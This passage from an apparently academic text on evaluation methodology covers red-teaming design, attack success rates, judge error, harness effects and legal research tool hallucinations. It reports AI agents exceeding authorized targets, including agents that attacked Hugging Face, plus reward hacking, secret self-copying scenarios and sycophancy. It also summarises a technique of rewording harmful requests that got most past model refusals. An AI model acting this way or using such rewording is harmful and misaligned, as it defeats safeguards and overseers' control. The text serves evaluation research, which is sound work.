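The closest available test is red-teaming, in which skilled people attack the finished system with a stated level of access and amount of time. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a later chapter of its textbook, contrasts 50 testers who spend an hour each on many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. Because the first plan is more likely to find a neglected type of attack and the second is more likely to find attacks that take a long time to discover, a developer who has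 used only one can't honestly claim the benefits of both.

A failed attack campaign with many prompts is also weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last response, has run one trial, because the messages aren't independent. A second trial needs a different person, or at least no knowledge carried over from the first.

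A single attack campaign tells us more about a model's safety the better it separates unsafe models from safe ones. In Kaur's illustrative figures, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure lowers those odds by only a third. Evaluators can estimate the rate for unsafe models by attacking a model they know to be vulnerable, though Kaur says that laboratories almost never publish the result. The rate for acceptable models is harder to estimate because evaluators need a model that everyone accepts as safe enough.

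### When can two attack success rates be compared?

Red-teamers usually report an attack success rate, which readers use to compare models or attack methods. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many of these comparisons are unsound. They consider two rates comparable if both are valid measurements of quantities that it makes sense to compare. In practice, an evaluator needs to check the goals, the attacker's effort, the number of attempts and the scorer.

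The goals are the harmful things the attacker tries to obtain. If one study asks for recipes for nerve agents and another for rude limericks, we can learn little about the models by comparing their rates. Some test sets also contain goals that no model needs to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study by Chu and colleagues, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activity clearly violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable.

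A set of goals can also go out of date. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) used 100 goals from a popular benchmark and found that even newer models complied with some of them when asked directly. It suggests that some goals may no longer breach current policies. If so, a company could raise its model's measured attack success rate just by relaxing its rules.

Effort covers the attackers' knowledge, access and time. An attack prepared on the target model is a different test from one prepared on another model and then carried over. The same model could have an attack success rate of 5% after ten minutes and 20% after a week.

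The number of attempts can matter more than anything else. Despite its name, an attack success rate usually counts the share of goals that the attacker achieves, not the share of attempts that succeed. If each attempt at a goal has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If an attack has a 1% chance of achieving its goal on each attempt, it has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for an older one. The 89% came from selecting the most promising of 392 responses to each request, while the 31% came from a single response. These figures can't show that the newer method is better, though it may well be. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the older method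 392 attempts as well.

They also found that simply repeating a request can work about as well as a specialized attack. They sent each of the 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times with the model's randomness set high, and the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best specialized method in Chu and colleagues' study reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

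The average single-attempt success rate is not enough to calculate the success rate over many attempts. In the refusal example, eight of 200 requests got through. If every request has a 4% chance of getting through each time, an attacker who tries each one 50 times will succeed with about 87% of them. If the same eight always get through and the others never do, the attacker will still succeed with 4%. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore recommends reporting how the chance of success varies across requests.

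Published figures don't always allow this. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model. The card reports that four of 328 held-out prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can't tell from the card what share of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

The scorer can create a difference where there is none. If α is the true success rate, the expected observed rate is

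observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that each have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The judge's TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 on the first model and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second, so the observed success rates are 46% and 60%. Using the same judge for both models therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, even if it is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a study of real models in which the judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm, but rarely did so with other models.

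False positives matter most when attacks seldom succeed. If the true success rate is 4%, the TPR is 0.90 and the FPR is 0.05, the observed success rate is 8.4%, and more than half of the reported successes are false positives.

Stanford AIMS Lab requires equal error rates for a valid comparison. This is stricter than necessary, because an evaluator who has measured the errors on each model can solve the equation for α:

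α = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example of the two models, this gives 50% for both. But to estimate the error rates, the evaluator needs people to check enough responses from each model and each kind of attack. Few studies report such checks.

### What the AdvBench and HarmBench result shows

When Golchin and Wetter removed trigger wording from the AdvBench requests, mean attack success across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. On HarmBench, a similar collection, it was 10.55% before the rewriting and 79.10% afterwards.

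On AdvBench, the models refused or otherwise failed to help with about 96% of the original requests. That figure may be reliable, and it still supports the claim that these models rarely help when someone states a harmful aim in alarming words, but it doesn't support the broader claim that they refuse harmful requests however people phrase them. The new result is strong evidence against that broader claim. The attackers' cases don't have to be a random sample to refute it, because one family of phrasings that reliably gets through is enough. The rise also appeared on a third set of requests that Golchin and Wetter hadn't used to develop their rewriting, so it probably isn't limited to AdvBench and HarmBench.

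The exact size of the rise is uncertain because GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses, and its judging instructions were different for the rewritten requests. Responses to those requests had to be practical as well as unsafe to count as successes. That extra condition can only have lowered the later figures, but the judge could have been more lenient or more severe in other ways. Still, judging errors can hardly explain the whole rise. If the true rate on AdvBench had stayed at 3.86%, the judge would have had to mark about 87% of the unsuccessful responses as successes.

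The reason the models responded differently is less clear. Golchin and Wetter conclude that trigger wording largely drives refusals, but the rewriting changed more than individual words, so the figures don't isolate the effect of vocabulary. The models may recognize harm when a request states it openly but fail to infer it when the request only implies it. That weakness would be different from reacting to alarming words, and it might need different training. Golchin and Wetter also set reasoning to low or off on the models that allowed it, and didn't test whether more reasoning would help a model work out what a request is for.

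The result also doesn't measure how often real attackers succeed. Golchin and Wetter say that even minimally skilled attackers rarely use the blunt language of these test sets. This is plausible, but they offer no sample of real attacks as evidence. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks, and considers building one a higher priority than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Without one, nobody can say whether the original requests or the rewritten ones are closer to what a deployed model receives.

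A developer could respond by training her model on requests rewritten in the same way. If attack success then fell back to 4%, she would have evidence that the model resists that kind of rewriting. To claim that it resists new attacks, she would need to test it on a family of attacks not used in its training and let people who had studied the retrained model try to break it.

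## Does it carry over to other models, later versions and complete systems?

The developer's 200 responses all came from one model build, so for a claim about models in general she has a sample of one.

### Lineages as the unit of evidence

Testing more models adds little evidence that a result carries over if the models are closely related. A company may release a small and a large version of a model, each with and without extended reasoning, and update them every few months using much the same training data. Other companies may then train their own models on the outputs of these models, which is called distillation. Models related in these ways form a lineage and tend to share faults. Reynolds warns that a shared lineage can make evidence look independent when it isn't.

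The design effect applies to models as it did to templates. Suppose an evaluator tests 12 models, four from each of three lineages, and results within a lineage have a correlation of 0.8. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.8, or 3.4, so the 12 models provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Testing 20 models from each lineage, 60 in all, would raise that number only to 3.7.

A clean result across several lineages still leaves a lot open. If a behaviour appears in all of n independent lineages, the largest share of exceptions compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

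1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For five lineages this is 45%, and for ten it is 26%. She would need 59 lineages to get below 5%. The formula also assumes that the tested lineages are a random sample of those the claim covers, which they can't be if the claim covers next year's models.

Not every claim needs to be tested on new lineages. If the developer wants to know only whether refusals persist through her own company's routine updates, other builds from the same lineage are the right cases to test. But lineages can be hard to identify. A company may train a new model from scratch and keep the old name, or two companies' models may be related through distillation that neither discloses. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) adds that models train on overlapping internet text and that laboratories optimize for the same known benchmarks, so even separate lineages aren't fully independent.

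How far a result extends to a new model also depends on the behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 model entries on nine behavioural tests, each divided into conditions such as school subjects or task scenarios. For each model, they averaged the other models' behaviour in every condition and checked whether the average predicted where this model would do worst. Three models appeared twice, with and without reasoning, so they left out the other version when predicting either one.

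The correlation between prediction and behaviour averaged 0.53. It was 0.89 for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but −0.09 on one test of whether agents keep to a policy. They then estimated how much of the reliable variation belonged to the individual model:

model-specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation with the other models' average and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise would allow. The share was about 0.04 for capability and as high as 0.97 for agents' compliance with policies. Blandfort and Pawar use these figures only to rank the tests, because the values depend on which models are in the pool. Still, an evaluator could predict fairly well which subjects a new model will do poorly on, but could hardly predict when it will break a policy. The correlations also don't measure overall levels, so a new model could have the same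 weak spots as the others and misbehave twice as often.

### Do the items work in the same way for every lineage?

Comparing lineages by their scores requires measurement invariance, which means that items relate to the construct in the same way in each group. For an ability test, the condition is

P(correct | ability, lineage) = P(correct | ability)

Two equally able models must therefore have the same chance of passing each item, whichever lineage they come from.

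Suppose two models both have an ability of 1 in the formula that Desai and colleagues used, where the chance of a correct answer depends on ability minus difficulty. On 80 of 100 items, the difficulty is 0 for both models, so each has a 73% chance of being right. The other 20 items use a table format that is common in the training data of the first model's lineage and rare in that of the second's. Their difficulty is 0 for the first model but 2 for the second, which lowers the second model's chance to 27%. The first model scores about 73 and the second about 64. Their accuracy on these items differs by nine points even though they have the same level of the ability that the test is supposed to measure.

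Refusals can also make the same items measure different things in different models. Desai and colleagues counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals as wrong answers. Because it refused most of the items, they tested its willingness to answer rather than the knowledge they tested in models that answered.

The usual check is to compare models from two lineages that have similar scores on the rest of the test, and look for items that are still harder for one lineage. This can't detect a fault that affects most of the items, because the scores used to match the models would be faulty too. It also requires many models from each lineage, and those models are related to one another. The results apply to the two lineages tested and don't show how the items would behave in a third.

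### One general ability, or several?

Factor analysis gives a broader view of whether results extend across models. If models that do well on one benchmark do well on all of them, a single number summarizes most of the differences between models. The first principal component is the weighted total of scores that captures the most variance. Psychologists typically find that it accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in people's scores on mental tests.

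In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for such a factor across 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to Krakauer, it accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because they found little evidence that the models could solve unfamiliar problems. The 591 models may also provide less evidence than that count suggests, because the number of separate lineages among them would matter more.

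Krakauer asked whether the factor had changed over time, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics and coding.

| Release period | Models | Variance in the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024, with reasoning models | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that the general factor weakened as laboratories began to specialize, but acknowledges that the last figure is weak evidence. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models from the middle period to remove any relation between the benchmarks, the 95th percentile for the first component was also 64%. Chance would produce such a value more often with only four models.

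Krakauer puts more weight on the first component's fall from 92% to 77% between the first two periods when he adds a fifth benchmark, with seven models in each period. Average performance rose from 59% to 80% over the same time, so some of the fall may have come from scores bunching near the top. When he pooled all the models on the original four benchmarks, the first component stayed above 90% throughout. This is partly because later models are better at everything, but the figure was still 81% after he removed the time trend. No second factor passed his statistical test in any period where he could run it.

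A later analysis, *One Capability or Many?* (2026), doesn't show a collapse either. The first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in a snapshot of frontier models, and the paper's test also retained a single factor. The percentages in these analyses come from different benchmarks and different ranges of models, so putting them in date order doesn't show a trend.

A strong general factor is a fair reason to expect that a new model with high scores on several capability benchmarks will do well on similar ones, but it doesn't establish invariance. Krakauer checked whether the weight of each benchmark in the first component shifted as he added models one at a time. The component never rotated by more than 0.57 degrees with four benchmarks, but with five it rotated by 6.4 degrees when he added DeepSeek V3. Stable weights are encouraging, but a benchmark can be tied equally closely to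 ability in two lineages and still be harder for one of them.

### Two scores for one model on the same day

A benchmark tests a model together with the software around it, called the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals a system has to work out by playing. Its scores reflect how efficiently the system plays compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model under two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by OpenAI to also preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

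| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points in one column and about three in the other, so conclusions about its effect also depend on the harness.

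The 62.7% can be used to compare models that all get the same minimal interface, while the 99.9% applies to Astra with its provider's tools for managing memory, and neither is the model's "real" score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and the 7.8% that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. When both models use the same harness, the gap is 62.7% to 7.8%, which is still very large.

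OpenAI had argued in July that the official harness understated its models' performance. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the company retained the model's reasoning and summarized old messages instead of discarding them. OpenAI trains and deploys its models with both settings, so it recommends evaluations that use them. It has an obvious interest in the higher score, but the recommendation is sensible for a customer choosing a product with those settings.

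ARC Prize replies that a shared interface gives a consistent comparison across providers, and it will now publish both results. But a shared interface doesn't guarantee invariance. A harness that discards reasoning may hurt a model trained to rely on that reasoning more than it hurts other models. Part of the gap between two models would then reflect how well each one suits the harness.

An evaluator also can't work out one harness's score from the other's. The two settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games, but applying the same factor to Astra's 62.7% would give about 180%, which is impossible. If a third harness lets the model write and run its own code, as one of ARC Prize's other experiments did, the evaluator has to test that combination too.

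### From answers on a questionnaire to the conduct of an agent

Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that the answers are poor evidence of how agents built on the same model would behave. Anyone who treats the answers as such evidence assumes that responses to short descriptions extend to behaviour in real situations once software gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. They call this assumption scaffold-generalization.

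In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that it will be replaced tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, and must say whether it would. An agent in that position would see colleagues arranging lunch, a fire-safety policy and an email about a software update. It would have to notice that the update meant its own replacement and think of copying itself on its own. It would also act in many small steps and respond to their effects, while its scaffold prompted it to plan and stored information for later. Good answers to the questionnaire could therefore come from a process that the agent never uses.

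Their most direct evidence comes from Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models which usually refused harmful requests often carried them out when placed in an agent scaffold, even without an attack. Kumar and colleagues found much the same for agents that use a web browser. Results showing that tools make models more accurate are less relevant because they concern what a model can do, not what it tends to do.

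A questionnaire can still be useful when its scores differ from how models behave as agents. If every model behaved 20 points worse as an agent, the questionnaire would still rank them correctly. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that their evidence is preliminary and that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat.

Studies that compare models directly suggest that the rankings often fail as well, as Jung and colleagues found with sexism and racism. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) tested 25 models on four traits and found that their self-reports frequently failed to predict how they ranked in scenarios derived from the same statements. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits specific to language models, such as unnecessary disclaimers, instead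 of using human personality tests. The five resulting scales were highly reliable, but their average correlation with human ratings of the models' open-ended responses was only 0.09. The scales therefore failed to predict even ordinary text responses produced without a scaffold.

*AgentHabit* (2026) compared how 14 models described themselves with how they behaved in actual agent tasks, across 23 kinds of behaviour, and found only partial agreement. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which models can state that taking turns solves a coordination game but then fail to take turns.

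Blandfort and Pawar offer a reason for the weak results. Models' predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with their actual behaviour, rising to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test items. Their answers to the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The answers seem to draw on a general picture of AI assistants, so a buyer can't learn much from them about the particular model she is considering.

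The best reply is that most researchers have used the wrong questionnaires. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers to a fine-grained questionnaire predicted their behaviour in the same session about as well as people's stated intentions predict what people do, and far better than a standard personality test did. When the questions and the task came in separate sessions, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but they predicted honesty and results on a test of implicit associations about as well as before.

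This is good evidence against dismissing all questionnaires. But same-session agreement may partly reflect a model staying consistent with answers still in its context, and an agent at work usually hasn't just filled in a questionnaire. So the links that held across separate sessions are the ones worth testing in agents. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young could accept that, since they want questionnaires validated before anyone uses them to judge agents.

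### Testing each extension

To support a claim about new model lineages, the evaluator holds out each lineage in turn, along with every model known to be related to it. Holding out single models would leave their relatives in the data and make prediction look easier than it is. She predicts the held-out lineage's results from the others, records the prediction before testing, and reports each lineage's results separately. She also checks whether the test items work the same way across lineages.

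To test whether a prediction rule carries over to later versions, an evaluator should fit it on models released before a certain date and test it on those released afterwards. Random holdouts are misleading here because they let her use newer models to predict older ones. When a new build arrives, she should run it alongside the old one with the same harness and scorer. She needs the original items to measure the change, and fresh ones in case the developer has trained the new build on the originals.

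Results can change greatly between versions of a model. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none, so the older model's rate would have been a very poor prediction of the newer one's. This is the developer's own result, and how much a zero shows depends on the number of cases tested. Zero in 100, for example, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The test also drew on an incident that OpenAI already knew about, and a different test of staying within bounds could put the two models in the opposite order.

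To check whether results for a model carry over to agents, the evaluator can test several builds both on their own and inside several scaffolds. If each scaffold shifts every build's score by a similar amount, she can still rank the agents by the bare models' scores. If each scaffold favours different builds, she has to test the agents themselves. Testing with one scaffold isn't enough for a general claim, because customers can build their own.

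Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also suggest testing questionnaires on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately trained to show a known bad tendency. A questionnaire must at least pick out these models to count as measuring that tendency, but a deliberately trained tendency may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

In *Propensity Inference* (2026), Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute varied the situation as well as the model. They changed 12 features of 11 test environments and estimated how each feature affected unsanctioned behaviour in 23 models. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing a goal. These explained about as much of the behaviour as the other six, and they didn't become more influential in more capable models.

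Estimates of this kind are more useful here than a single misbehaviour rate, because they can be used to predict behaviour in a new environment whose features are known. The sample for testing those predictions is still only 11 environments, however many times each model is run in them.

Reassuring results may not carry over either. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found a consistent gap between the preferences models expressed and those they acted on, but it didn't test the latest frontier models because of the cost. It warns that preference-seeking behaviour could still emerge in other deployment settings or future kinds of model.

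## Why can two sound studies fail to support a joint conclusion?

A claim about a finished product usually depends on several extensions at once, often studied by different people. Suppose a law firm wants an AI system to draft research memos. The developer has shown that the underlying model answers 90% of new legal questions correctly when it gets the relevant texts. Another team has shown that lawyers with a written checklist catch 99% of the invented citations in the system's drafts. A partner at the firm multiplies the model's 10% error rate by the lawyers' 1% miss rate and concludes that about one memo in a thousand should go out with a mistake.

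Both studies can be right and the partner's figure can still be badly wrong. Reynolds, whose example this closely follows, supposes that on 20% of requests the system's search misses a case that controls the answer. The resulting drafts contain no invented citations and nothing that looks odd, and the checklist doesn't require lawyers to run their own search. A fifth of the memos then reach clients with a serious defect. The developer's questions never involved a search, and the review team counted only invented citations, so neither study measured how often the search misses a controlling case.

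Reynolds calls the general point a non-composition principle. Let C₁ and C₂ be two inferences, and let Warr(C) mean that the evidence for C is strong enough for its declared use. Then

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing the first inference and using its conclusion as the starting point of the second. In words, good evidence for each of two steps isn't automatically good evidence for taking both. Some pairs of studies do combine, but someone has to show that they do.

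### Five fields

Broad nouns make the gaps hard to see. A benchmark contains "legal tasks" and a firm performs "legal tasks", so it seems natural that a score on one should say something about the other. Reynolds replaces the noun with a record of five fields:

N = ⟨object, population, conditions, outcome, period⟩

Here are the records for the developer's benchmark and for the work that the firm wants to predict.

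| Field | Benchmark | Firm's memos |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One model build | Model, search index, prompts and lawyers' review |
| Population | New questions written from the benchmark's templates | Two kinds of request, drawn from the firm's logs |
| Conditions | Relevant texts supplied, no search | The firm's own database and review instructions |
| Outcome | Correct answer | Serious defect left in the final memo |
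| Period | The week of the test | The next six months |

The population is stated as a rule for admitting cases, because a label like "legal tasks" doesn't let anyone check whether two sets of cases match. Where the two studies differ on a field, the firm needs either separate evidence that the difference doesn't matter or a measurement of how much it does. These studies differ on all five fields, so the firm needs such evidence or a measurement for each.

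A mismatch in a single field can be enough to prevent a joint conclusion. In the CaseHOLD benchmark, a model reads an extract from a court opinion and picks what an earlier case decided from five options, one of which is always right. In practice, a lawyer's search often turns up nothing that fits, so Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, removed the right option from 1,670 of the 5,314 items and added "none of these". Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.2% on the original benchmark, the best of six generative models. When the right holding was missing, it still picked a wrong one 37.8% of the time, and the other five models did so more often, up to 85.6%. The models ran on low reasoning settings or had none, so stronger settings might give different rates. But the 88.2% score could not have revealed the problem, because every original item includes the right answer.

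### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Vendors of legal research tools have made a similar leap, from a property of one component, the database, to the accuracy of the whole product's answers. Their products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database and gives the documents it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on trusted content.

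In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested the claim on 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly beforehand so that they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. People with legal training scored the answers by hand, counting an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
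|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Over 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | Over 17% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have similar hallucination rates for different reasons. Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to most questions, and nearly half of its complete answers were wrong. A fourth rater who rescored 48 of the responses agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time, so the exact percentages could change a little.

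LexisNexis's claim is true in the narrow sense that its links lead to real documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it offered a real case with a real citation. The vendor records whether a citation leads to a real document, but a lawyer needs that document to support the point. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes that evaluators score this support directly, taking account of jurisdiction, date and the standing of the source.

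Reynolds fairly describes this episode as close to his counterexample. It differs in that the vendors had published no study of the finished product, so there was no sound study of it that could fail to combine with another. He also equates the incomplete answers with his missing authorities, but the match is loose because an incomplete answer is a refusal or a statement without a citation, and a lawyer can see either one.

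The figures are also old. Magesh and colleagues ran their questions between March and May 2024, and LexisNexis released a second version of its tool soon afterwards. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that both vendors disputed the findings and have since launched new products. Thomson Reuters cited lower rates from its internal tests.

The five fields show how far two newer measurements are from the 2024 test, though both look like updates to it. Vals AI's *VLAIR* report (October 2025) tested four products on questions from law firms. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) analysed eight systems that researchers had built by pairing each of two search methods with four language models.

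| Field | 2024 test | 2025 report | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Lexis and Westlaw tools | Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage, ChatGPT | Eight research systems |
| Population | 202 questions on US law | 200 questions on US law | 317 questions on EU data protection and a national civil code |
| Conditions | Typed into each product's chat window | Mostly sent by software, with the jurisdiction named | Two search methods, four models |
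| Outcome | False statement or unsupportive source | Accuracy score, with partial credit | At least one unsupported or contradicted claim |
| Period | March to May 2024 | July 2025 | Published August 2026 |
| Result | 17% to 33% hallucinated | 78% to 81% accuracy | 8% to 48% of answers affected |

Neither study gives a current rate for Lexis or Westlaw. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders are missing from the 2025 report. Vals AI also lets vendors withdraw before publication, which may bias the published results upward.

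Court records show that newer tools still produce errors, but not how often. In April 2026, a US appeals court found in *United States v. Farris* that a brief a lawyer's office had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel contained false quotations, although the cases the brief cited were real. Demir cites a public tracker of 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations. In 933 of them, someone had cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support.

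The 2026 analysis also contains a real example of results that don't combine. On the civil code questions, replacing keyword search with a search by meaning cut the share of affected answers from 41.1% to 13.7% when the model was Mixtral-8x7B. With keyword search, GPT-5 had the lowest share of the four models, at 8.3%. A buyer who knew only these results might pair GPT-5 with the search by meaning, and would get 22.0%. The search method that helped one model hurt the other. A stricter count, covering only contradicted claims, shows the same reversal on a smaller scale. (For GPT-5 with keyword search, the stricter count is higher than the broader one, which shouldn't be possible if both cover the same claims, so the exact figures need some caution.)

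### When the studies meet and the answer is still wrong

Matching all five fields doesn't guarantee that two results combine. Suppose one study relates benchmark scores to defects in drafts, and another measures how many draft defects lawyers remove, using the same systems and the same requests. Let B be a system's benchmark result, D whether a draft has a defect, and Z whether the final memo has one. The firm wants P(Z | B), the chance of a final defect given the benchmark result:

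P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D, B) × P(D | B), summed over the values of D

The first study supplies P(D | B). The second supplies P(Z | D), the chance that a defect survives review, averaged over all the systems. But the formula requires P(Z | D, B), the chance that a defect survives review when it comes from a system with that particular score. The firm can safely substitute P(Z | D) if B and Z are conditionally independent given D, which means that once we know a draft is defective, also knowing the system's score doesn't help us predict whether a lawyer will catch the defect.

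Suppose two systems each write 100 drafts, and no draft has more than one defect. Lawyers catch every invented citation, because a search for it finds nothing, but they catch only half of the omitted authorities.

| | High scorer | Low scorer | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted authorities | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Invented citations | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Defects caught | 6 | 39 | 45 |
| Final defects predicted from the average catch rate | 1 | 4 | 5 |
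| Actual final defects | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Review catches 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. Applying that average to each system predicts final defect rates of 1% for the high scorer and 4% for the low scorer. The true rates are 4% and 1%, so a firm that trusted the prediction would buy the worse system. In the formula, the probability that a defect survives review is 0.40 for the high scorer and 0.025 for the low scorer, so the average survival probability of 0.10 is wrong for both. The correct values give final defect rates of 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.04 and 0.025 × 0.40 = 0.01. Checking the total wouldn't expose the mistake, because the predicted and true totals are both five defects.

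The reversal depends on lawyers being very good at spotting inventions. If they missed one invented citation in ten, the high scorer would end with 4.2 defects and the low scorer with 4.8, so the benchmark would rank the systems correctly. In this example, the ranking reverses only if lawyers miss omissions more than six times as often as inventions.

There is some reason to expect such a difference, though the evidence here is argument and testimony rather than a measured catch rate. Magesh and colleagues argue that a real case cited for the wrong point is harder to spot than an invented one, because the reader has to open the case and understand it. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described this experience with the Westlaw and Lexis tools. An omitted case is presumably even harder to spot, because the reader has no citation to look up.

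Product design can make errors harder to detect. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool state rules from overruled cases without citing those cases. They suspect that the software suppresses citations to cases Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, it also removes the clue that would have led a lawyer to the error.

Reynolds adds that uncertainty and shared sources of error have to carry over from one study to the next. For example, if both teams took their lists of controlling cases from the same incomplete database, both lists would omit the same cases, and the teams' agreement would reassure the firm without good reason.

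### The legal audit

Reynolds describes a hypothetical law firm that tolerates defects in up to 3% of final memos. The firm scores the same memos before and after review, so it doesn't have to multiply rates. Two lawyers list the controlling authorities for each request before anyone sees a draft, so that the standard doesn't depend on what the system found. The firm takes only one request from each client file. It also produces a second draft of every memo with irrelevant cases added to the search results, and gives the two versions to different reviewers.

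| Request | Defective drafts | Defective final memos | Net reduction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 (at most 2.35%) | 97% | Supported |
| The same, with irrelevant cases | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 (at most 3.11%) | 96% | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 (at least 5.90%) | 65% | Defeated |
| The same, with irrelevant cases | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 (at least 8.41%) | 61% | Defeated |

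The net reduction varies with the type of request, even with the same application and review instructions. Pooling the two ordinary conditions gives an average reduction of 79%. If the firm applied that average to the termination-clause drafts, it would predict defects in 4% of final memos and reject a use that in fact passed.

The firm's decision also depends on more than the supported verdict. Reynolds has the firm compare mandatory review with other policies, such as using the system only to suggest searches, and weigh lawyers' time and client confidentiality as well as the defects.

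### Composition, convergence and replacement

The audit doesn't show that the developer's benchmark predicts anything at the firm. The firm tested only one application, so the benchmark score is the same for all 400 requests and can't explain why one memo failed and another didn't. Reynolds calls this relation "replacement": direct evidence from the firm's own work makes the benchmark unnecessary for the decision, but neither supports nor weakens the benchmark's broader claim.

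The partner assumed composition at the start, meaning that one study's conclusion could serve as the next study's premise. To test this, the firm would have to run several systems on the same requests and check whether their benchmark scores predict their defect rates. The sample size would then be the number of systems. With three systems, the rankings by benchmark score and by defect rate would agree perfectly by chance one time in six, however many requests the firm used.

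Studies converge when they support the same claim without relying on each other's results. The 2024 test, the 2025 report and the 2026 analysis converge on the claim that giving a model access to legal sources doesn't eliminate its mistakes. Together they support this claim better than any one of them does alone, because they cover different tools, questions and scorers. They don't converge on a current error rate for Westlaw, since two of them never tested it.

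Reynolds suggests telling these apart by asking whether the final claim would still stand without the earlier study. The firm's verdict on termination clauses would still stand, so its study replaces the benchmark.

### Is the principle trivial?

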